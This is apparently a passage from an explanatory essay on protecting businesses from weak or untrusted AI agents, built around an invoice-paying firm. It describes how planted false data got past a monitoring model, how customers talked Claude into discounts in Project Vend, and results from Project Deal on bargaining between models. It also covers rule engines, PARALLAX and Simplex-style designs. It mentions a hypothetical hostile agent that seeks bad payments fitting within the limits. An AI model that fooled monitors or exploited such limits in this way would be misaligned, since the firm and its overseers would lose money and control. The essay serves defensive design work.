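However, false data can defeat a monitor without giving it any instructions. In the GPT-5.2 tests, one defence was a model that checked whether the agent's actions still served the user's request. It allowed 94 of the 108 false-data attacks and referred the other 14 to a person. It identified the planted data as the reason in only one of those 14 cases. The agent was doing what the user had asked, but with wrong values, so the monitor had no reason to object to its intentions. A reviewer that compares the account number with the supplier file would do better, because it has evidence that the attacker didn't write.

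A monitor that misunderstands an attack can also block attempts to stop it. In August 2026, Willison discussed a case where Claude Code's automatic reviewer had allowed a command that started a malicious program. Claude then noticed the problem and tried to stop the program, but the reviewer blocked that command. Willison later accepted a reader's point that this wasn't a classic prompt injection, because Claude had not followed instructions planted on a website. He advised running such agents in an isolated environment with restricted network access and no stored passwords.

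### Customers who simply ask

An outsider can also profit from a model without planting hidden commands. Exploitability is the degree to which someone who studies a model can make it fail predictably and gain from the failure. Suppose the planner in version B settles disputed bills by always meeting the supplier halfway. If it offers $1,000 and the supplier asks for $1,200, they settle on $1,100. A supplier who has noticed the habit will ask for $3,000 and get $2,000, though each concession looks reasonable.

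In 2025, Anthropic let Claude run a small shop in its San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. Claude had a planner's authority: it chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over the company's chat system. Customers talked it into handing out discount codes just by asking, which took no technical skill. It also gave some goods away, including a tungsten cube, and sold metal cubes for less than it had paid for them. Many of the customers were Anthropic employees who enjoyed testing its limits, so ordinary shoppers might have cost it less.

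A monitor that compared each sale price with the purchase price could have stopped the sales below cost. It would have had more trouble with the discounts, because a shop may have good reasons to give a discount and the harm came from giving so many.

### Bargaining between unequal models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) measured what a weaker model loses when it negotiates with a stronger one. In December 2025, 69 employees let Claude buy and sell belongings for them, with a budget of $100 each. Claude first interviewed each person about what they wanted to sell or buy and at what price. The Claude agents then posted offers, bargained and made deals without consulting anyone.

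Anthropic ran the same market four times in parallel. In two runs, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's strongest model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest, instead. Participants did not know that the models differed. They exchanged goods according to only one of the all-Opus runs. The agents in that run made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

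Opus did better than Haiku on most measures. People it represented completed about two more deals each. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. These differences are about 12% to 13% of the average price of $20.05. In one case, Haiku sold a broken folding bicycle for $38, and Opus sold it to the same buyer for $65. The average price was $24.18 when an Opus seller dealt with a Haiku buyer and $18.63 when Opus was on both sides, though these averages may cover different items.

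People on the losing side mostly did not notice that they had done worse. Participants rated the fairness of Opus's deals at 4.05 on average and Haiku's at 4.06, on a scale where 4 meant fair to both parties. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred Opus's result and 11 preferred Haiku's.

Telling an agent to bargain hard had no significant effect on whether it sold an item, or on the sale price once Anthropic adjusted for the owner's asking price. A firm probably couldn't make up for a weak planner by adding a sentence to its instructions.

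The experiment was small, the participants were colleagues and volunteers, and nobody designed an agent to exploit Haiku's habits. Contracts between companies may also work quite differently from the sale of a used bicycle. But if the invoice firm's planner negotiated $1 million of purchases and paid 12% more than a stronger model would have, the extra $120,000 would equal six of the bad payments in the earlier example. The firm couldn't trace this loss to particular bad payments, because each price would be only slightly too high.

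In version A, the strong agent would negotiate, so the firm would avoid most of this loss if the agent were honest. The small reviewer could reject a price above some limit, but it would have little reason to reject any single deal that was slightly overpriced.

Anthropic could measure Haiku's disadvantage only because it had run the same market with both models. To make a similar comparison, the firm could have a stronger model, without access to payments, negotiate a sample of the same purchases in simulation, and then compare the prices.

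## Limits that make a weak planner safer

The firm can also reduce the harm from the planner's bad decisions without improving the planner. Software around the model can restrict which actions it takes, how much it spends and how soon its decisions become final. The firm needs to guard against incompetence, manipulation through planted text or false data, and exploitation by people who have learned the planner's habits. Most limits work much better against some of these failures than against others.

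### A fixed list of actions

A planner with a command line can do almost anything a person at the same computer could. The firm can instead give it a short list of actions whose fields accept only certain values. "Pay invoice" might accept only the number of an unpaid invoice, while software takes the account from the supplier file and the amount from the invoice. The planner then can't mistype an account number, and a planted instruction to change a supplier's bank details fails because no action on the list can change them. These limits work only if the planner has no other way to act. OpenCode's "Plan" mode removed a file-editing tool but left a shell that could change the same files.

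*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a strict version called the action-selector. The model turns a request into one or more predefined calls and never receives the results, so text in those results can't influence what it does next. An invoice planner can't work entirely this way because it needs information from the invoices. In a looser version, the model fixes its list of calls before any results come back, as CaMeL's planner does, but planted text can still change the values that go into the calls.

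Limiting a planner to a fixed list of actions does not stop it from choosing the wrong action on the list. For example, "Pay invoice 4117" is a valid action even if the goods never arrived.

Airbnb has measured both effects in its customer-support assistant (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *From Monolithic Blending to Agentic Orchestration*). In the old version, one large model chose the action and wrote the reply. In the new version, a model of the same kind, the orchestrator, can only make structured tool calls, such as selecting a reservation, offering a cancellation option or passing the customer to a person. A smaller model then writes the reply and can't choose a different action. Ordinary software rejects any action that is not on the list for that customer.

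Airbnb replayed the same customer messages through both versions. The old one referred to invented actions in 2.14% of turns and the new one in none. When the old version picked a reservation to show, it was right 8.3% of the time, compared with 89.1% for the new one. But the new version was more likely to pick nothing, and it found 67.3% of relevant reservations, compared with 75.2% for the old one. In 6,945 turns where only the old version had picked a reservation or listing, the new one gave a correct answer about 48% of the time.

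Choices among valid actions hardly improved. When the old version offered an action, the action was right 80.7% of the time, compared with 82.5% for a new configuration that met Airbnb's launch limits. The share of risky replies, such as false promises, did not change significantly either. The orchestrator is the larger of the two models, so the results don't show how well a weak planner would choose from a list of valid actions.

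### Rules outside the model

Some bad choices break a rule that software can check before the action happens, and the check gives the same result however confused the planner is. *Don't Make Models Guess Security and Safety* (Hong, She and colleagues, 2026) examined the requirements in three benchmarks and found that software could enforce 74% of them, with simple checks enough for 95% of those. One such requirement is that an airline's agent must not cancel a flight that has already flown.

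When these requirements appeared only in the model's instructions, agents broke them in 20% to 78% of tasks. Replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 cut the share of τ²-Bench runs with a violation from 52% to 20%. The rules eliminated a large class of violations, and the agents completed at least as many tasks as before. Hong and colleagues suggest that agents can learn from a refusal what to fix.

In *LEANGUARD*, Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026) tested rules on models closer in size to a trusted planner, with 0.8 billion to 27 billion parameters. They wrote the rules in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematical proofs, and proved that their software allows only actions that satisfy the written policy. The software takes its facts from the company's database, so planting a note that the customer has already agreed has no effect.

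On τ²-Bench, the unguarded agents made at least 33 calls that the policy forbade, and the guarded agents made none. When the software explained its refusals, task success fell only from 72.7% to 70.9%, which could be due to chance. A model acting as judge still found breaches of company policy in 6.5% of conversations, down from 9.7%. The judge makes mistakes, but many breaches seem to have fallen outside the rules the software enforced.

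On a benchmark of attacks, Sankar and colleagues also tried a much stricter setting in which the agents had permission to read records but not to change anything. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the agents' success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. Their success rate on the telecom tasks, which required no changes, did not fall.

### Spending limits, delays and second approvals

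Rules about single payments do little to stop someone who repeatedly gets small improper payments. A spending limit caps the total paid, and a rate limit caps the number of actions in an hour. Both work whatever the cause of the bad payments, but they take effect only after some money is lost, and a supplier who stays below the limit can keep taking small amounts. If the firm's 10,000 legitimate invoices come to $5 million, a spending limit on the whole batch can't be lower than that, so a limit for each supplier protects the firm better.

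Software has to apply such a limit to a shared total. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents with a joint budget of $100,000. Each sees only its own records, so both can spend at the same moment and together exceed the budget. A firm that ran several copies of its planner to process the invoices faster would have the same problem.

A delay, such as the 48 hours Railway applies to deletions, gives people time to notice any kind of bad decision. It helps most with mistakes that soon become obvious, such as paying twice, and least with exploitation, because a slightly padded invoice still looks normal two days later. Reversible steps have the same strengths and weaknesses, but some steps, such as bank transfers, are often hard to reverse.

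A second approver for costly actions can catch the planner's own mistakes if they look at the evidence independently. This is less reliable against manipulation, since a false delivery record that misled the planner may mislead the approver too.

### A planner that can only propose

*PARALLAX* (Fokou, 2026) combines several of these measures. The process that runs the language model can't open files or run commands, and it can connect over the network only to the model and to a separate program called the engine. It can therefore only propose actions to the engine, which checks each one and carries out those that pass.

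Fixed rules settle the clear cases. A pattern matcher and a small trained classifier examine others, and either can block an action. Harder cases go to a separate language model that sees only the proposed action. If that model is unsure, the case goes to a person. If a check crashes or the person doesn't answer within five minutes, the engine refuses the action. The engine saves a copy of any file before overwriting or deleting it.

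To test the engine, Fokou assumed that an attacker already controlled the planner and sent 280 harmful actions straight to the checks. The default configuration blocked 277 of them and none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest configuration blocked all 280, but also 18 legitimate ones. The fixed rules settled only 43 of the attacks, while the pattern matcher and classifier settled 163 and the language model 73.

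These results probably overstate how well the design works. Fokou reported them after adding rules and 17 patterns to close gaps found in early tests, so an attacker with new ideas might do better. There were no false alarms in 50 legitimate actions, but by the 3/n rule that is consistent with an actual false alarm rate of up to 6%. Fokou also simulated the people's answers, so the tests provide no evidence about how carefully a person would decide.

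The engine can't recall an email after it has been sent. It doesn't read a script before running it, and it doesn't stop a planner that takes too many actions that are each acceptable. The separate language model would also have limited use for the invoice firm. It gets no context, which makes it hard to manipulate, but "pay Acme $20,000" looks the same whether or not the firm owes the money.

Fokou's preliminary tests give one reason to think a weak planner needs such protection more than a strong one. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.1 8B refused every harmful request on their own. In a brief manual test, the smaller Qwen 2.5 3B did what it was asked, including deleting files.

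### Simple controllers for complex machines

Engineers faced a similar problem long before language models, because they often had to use controllers too complex to verify. One solution is the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs a machine only while a simple, verified controller could still take over safely.

Sha (2008), in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, explains the idea with a program that sorts lists quickly but that nobody can prove correct. A small verified program lets the fast program rearrange the items but not add, change or remove any, then checks that the result is in order. If the result is wrong or late, a slower program that has been proven correct sorts the list instead. The final answer is always right, however bad the fast program is.

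Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a complex normal flight controller and a secondary controller that uses control laws developed for the older 747. Under the normal controller, the aircraft should stay within the conditions in which the secondary one could keep it stable. More generally, *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) defines a state as recoverable if the simple controller can keep the machine safe from that point on. A verified decision module switches to the simple controller before the machine leaves the recoverable states.

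Vehicle engineers use a related design called doer/checker. The doer plans the vehicle's movements, and a simpler checker stops unsafe ones. *Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* (2019) warns against letting the doer overrule the checker. A simple checker might require so much space around obstacles that it keeps a car out of an alley the car could just fit through. If designers let the doer overrule the checker to avoid this, a faulty doer could also overrule it when the danger is real.

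Both designs rely on engineers verifying the simple component because they can't verify the complex one as thoroughly. Safety then depends only on the simple parts working correctly, as *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out for Simplex. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes an alternative to verifying the backup in advance, in which the system keeps calculating a safe path as it runs and can return to the latest one at any time.

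Simplex is a poor precedent for version B. A small language model is weak, but it isn't simple in the engineers' sense, because it has billions of parameters and nobody can prove how it will respond to an invoice. The simple backup controller in Simplex also only has to keep the machine safe, while the less capable model in version B has to do the whole job. Simplex better supports an arrangement in which a model of any size plans, ordinary software checks each payment, and the fallback is to hold the payment.

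### Work without a safe state

Simplex and doer/checker need a known safe state and a boundary that engineers can test. The invoice firm has both to some extent. It can usually hold a payment for a few days without harm, and software can test whether a payment exceeds the contract price. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) proposes a similar fallback, in which the agent takes no action, gives a short explanation and calls a person.

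Much office and software work has no such fallback. If a planner stops halfway through moving a database, both the old copy and the new one may be unusable. If a firm delays paying its insurance premium for too long, it may lose its cover.

The boundary is often missing too. Software can't test whether a settlement was fair or whether an email promised too much. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the ways an agent might fail are too open-ended for designers to list. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls adapting methods like Simplex to language models an open question. Where a boundary does exist, the complex controller has little freedom if the certified region is small. Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer try to reduce this limitation in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions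 of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026).

*Command Override Anti-Pattern for autonomous system safety* offers a test the firm could use. The firm would assume that the doer, here the planner, knows every detail of the design and tries to do as much harm as possible. If it could succeed, the doer itself needs a high level of assurance. A planner that can only pay invoices that match an order, to accounts on file, could do fairly little harm. One that can settle disputes could give away a great deal of money without breaking a rule, so the firm would still depend on its judgement.

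### People who choose between plans

The firm could also leave the final choice to people. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, the researcher Eric Drexler proposes that AI systems compete to suggest and criticise plans, while people choose which plan to use. Other AI systems advise those people and compete to point out problems. Specialised agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, and further systems check budgets and deadlines and report to people.

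Drexler does not require any of these systems to be weak or trustworthy. He argues that they would find it hard to collude if there were many of them, they had different histories and opposing aims, communication between them was limited, and each made its decisions only once. Any one critic might then expose a bad plan. The advantage over version B is that the invoice firm could use a strong model's plans without letting that model decide. But Drexler supports the proposal with arguments, not experiments, and models with similar training may be less diverse than it requires. The people who choose would also depend on their advisers for anything they couldn't check, as the small planner does.

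A common objection is that people who approve many requests stop reading them. Anthropic's testers, for example, refused dangerous commands less often as a session went on. Fokou's engine limits the number of requests for this reason, though Fokou did not measure whether the limit helps. Software could learn which requests a person always approves and approve them automatically, but Fokou points out that an attacker could exploit this by sending harmless requests first.

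This is a serious objection to having people approve every payment. At two minutes each, 10,000 payments would take 333 hours, and few people would stay alert for that long. The objection is weaker against Drexler's division, in which people would judge whole plans, because Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single requests. A finance manager could spend an hour a week choosing how the firm should treat late deliveries and disputed bills. Individual payments would still go out unread, so the firm would need other limits on them.

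### The invoice planner under limits

In the original example, the small planner made 50 bad payments and lost the firm $1,000,000. Suppose 30 of these came from its own mistakes, 12 from forged or altered documents, and 8 from suppliers who had learned its habits. The next table uses invented figures and adds one limit at a time. Each bad payment still costs $20,000, and each invoice that staff check costs $50.

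| Limits in force | Own mistakes | Manipulation | Exploitation | Loss from bad payments | Cost of staff checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 12 | 8 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Fixed list of actions | 20 | 4 | 2 | $520,000 | $15,000 |
| The above and matching rules | 10 | 3 | 1 | $280,000 | $35,000 |
| The above and a 48-hour delay | 5 | 2 | 1 | $160,000 | $35,000 |
| The above and a second approval | 2 | 1 | 1 | $80,000 | $60,000 |

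With the fixed list, the planner can only pay an invoice in full to the account on file, hold it or send it to staff. This prevents payments to a forger's account and stops the planner from compromising with suppliers, but staff must now handle 300 disputed or unusual invoices. The matching rules prevent duplicate payments and payments above the contract price, and send another 400 invoices to staff.

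During the delay, the manager who ordered the goods gets a notice and can object. The example assumes managers catch only six of the 14 remaining bad payments, because the rules have already removed the obvious ones. Finally, staff give a second approval to the 500 largest payments. The remaining exploitation comes from a supplier who bills a few extra hours within the contract limit, which looks normal at every check.

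A spending limit for each supplier would rarely change the result of an ordinary batch, so the table leaves it out. The limit would matter if somebody found a trick that worked every time.

The total cost is now $140,000, about a seventh of the original loss but still three times the $45,000 that version A loses with an honest agent. The firm could use the same limits in version A. If they stopped the same share of the hostile agent's 90 bad payments, about seven would go out, costing about $144,000 instead of $1.8 million. A hostile agent would look for payments that fit within the limits, so the real loss would probably be higher. Even so, good limits reduce the danger that version B is meant to avoid, so the firm has less reason to choose version B.

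The limits also cut the planner's choices for each invoice from 150 million possible instructions to three, or to two if every held invoice goes to staff anyway. The reviewer in version A has the same two options. Ordinary software in effect proposes each payment and the model answers yes or no, so the firm has turned its planner into a monitor.

The limits lower the firm's losses but remove most of what it wanted a planner for. The model can no longer settle a dispute, pay half now and half later, negotiate a price, or decide which suppliers to pay first when money is short. Staff handle 700 of the 10,000 invoices themselves, probably including most of the difficult ones, and approve another 500.

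The firm can leave the planner some discretion where even its worst choice would cost little. Suppose suppliers offer a 2% discount for early payment on $1 million of invoices. If the firm has enough cash, it could let the planner choose any payment date before the deadline. At worst, the firm would miss out on $20,000 in discounts. The firm could also let the planner settle disputes of up to $200 each, up to a total of $5,000 a month. Suppliers who learned the planner's habits could then never collect more than that monthly total.
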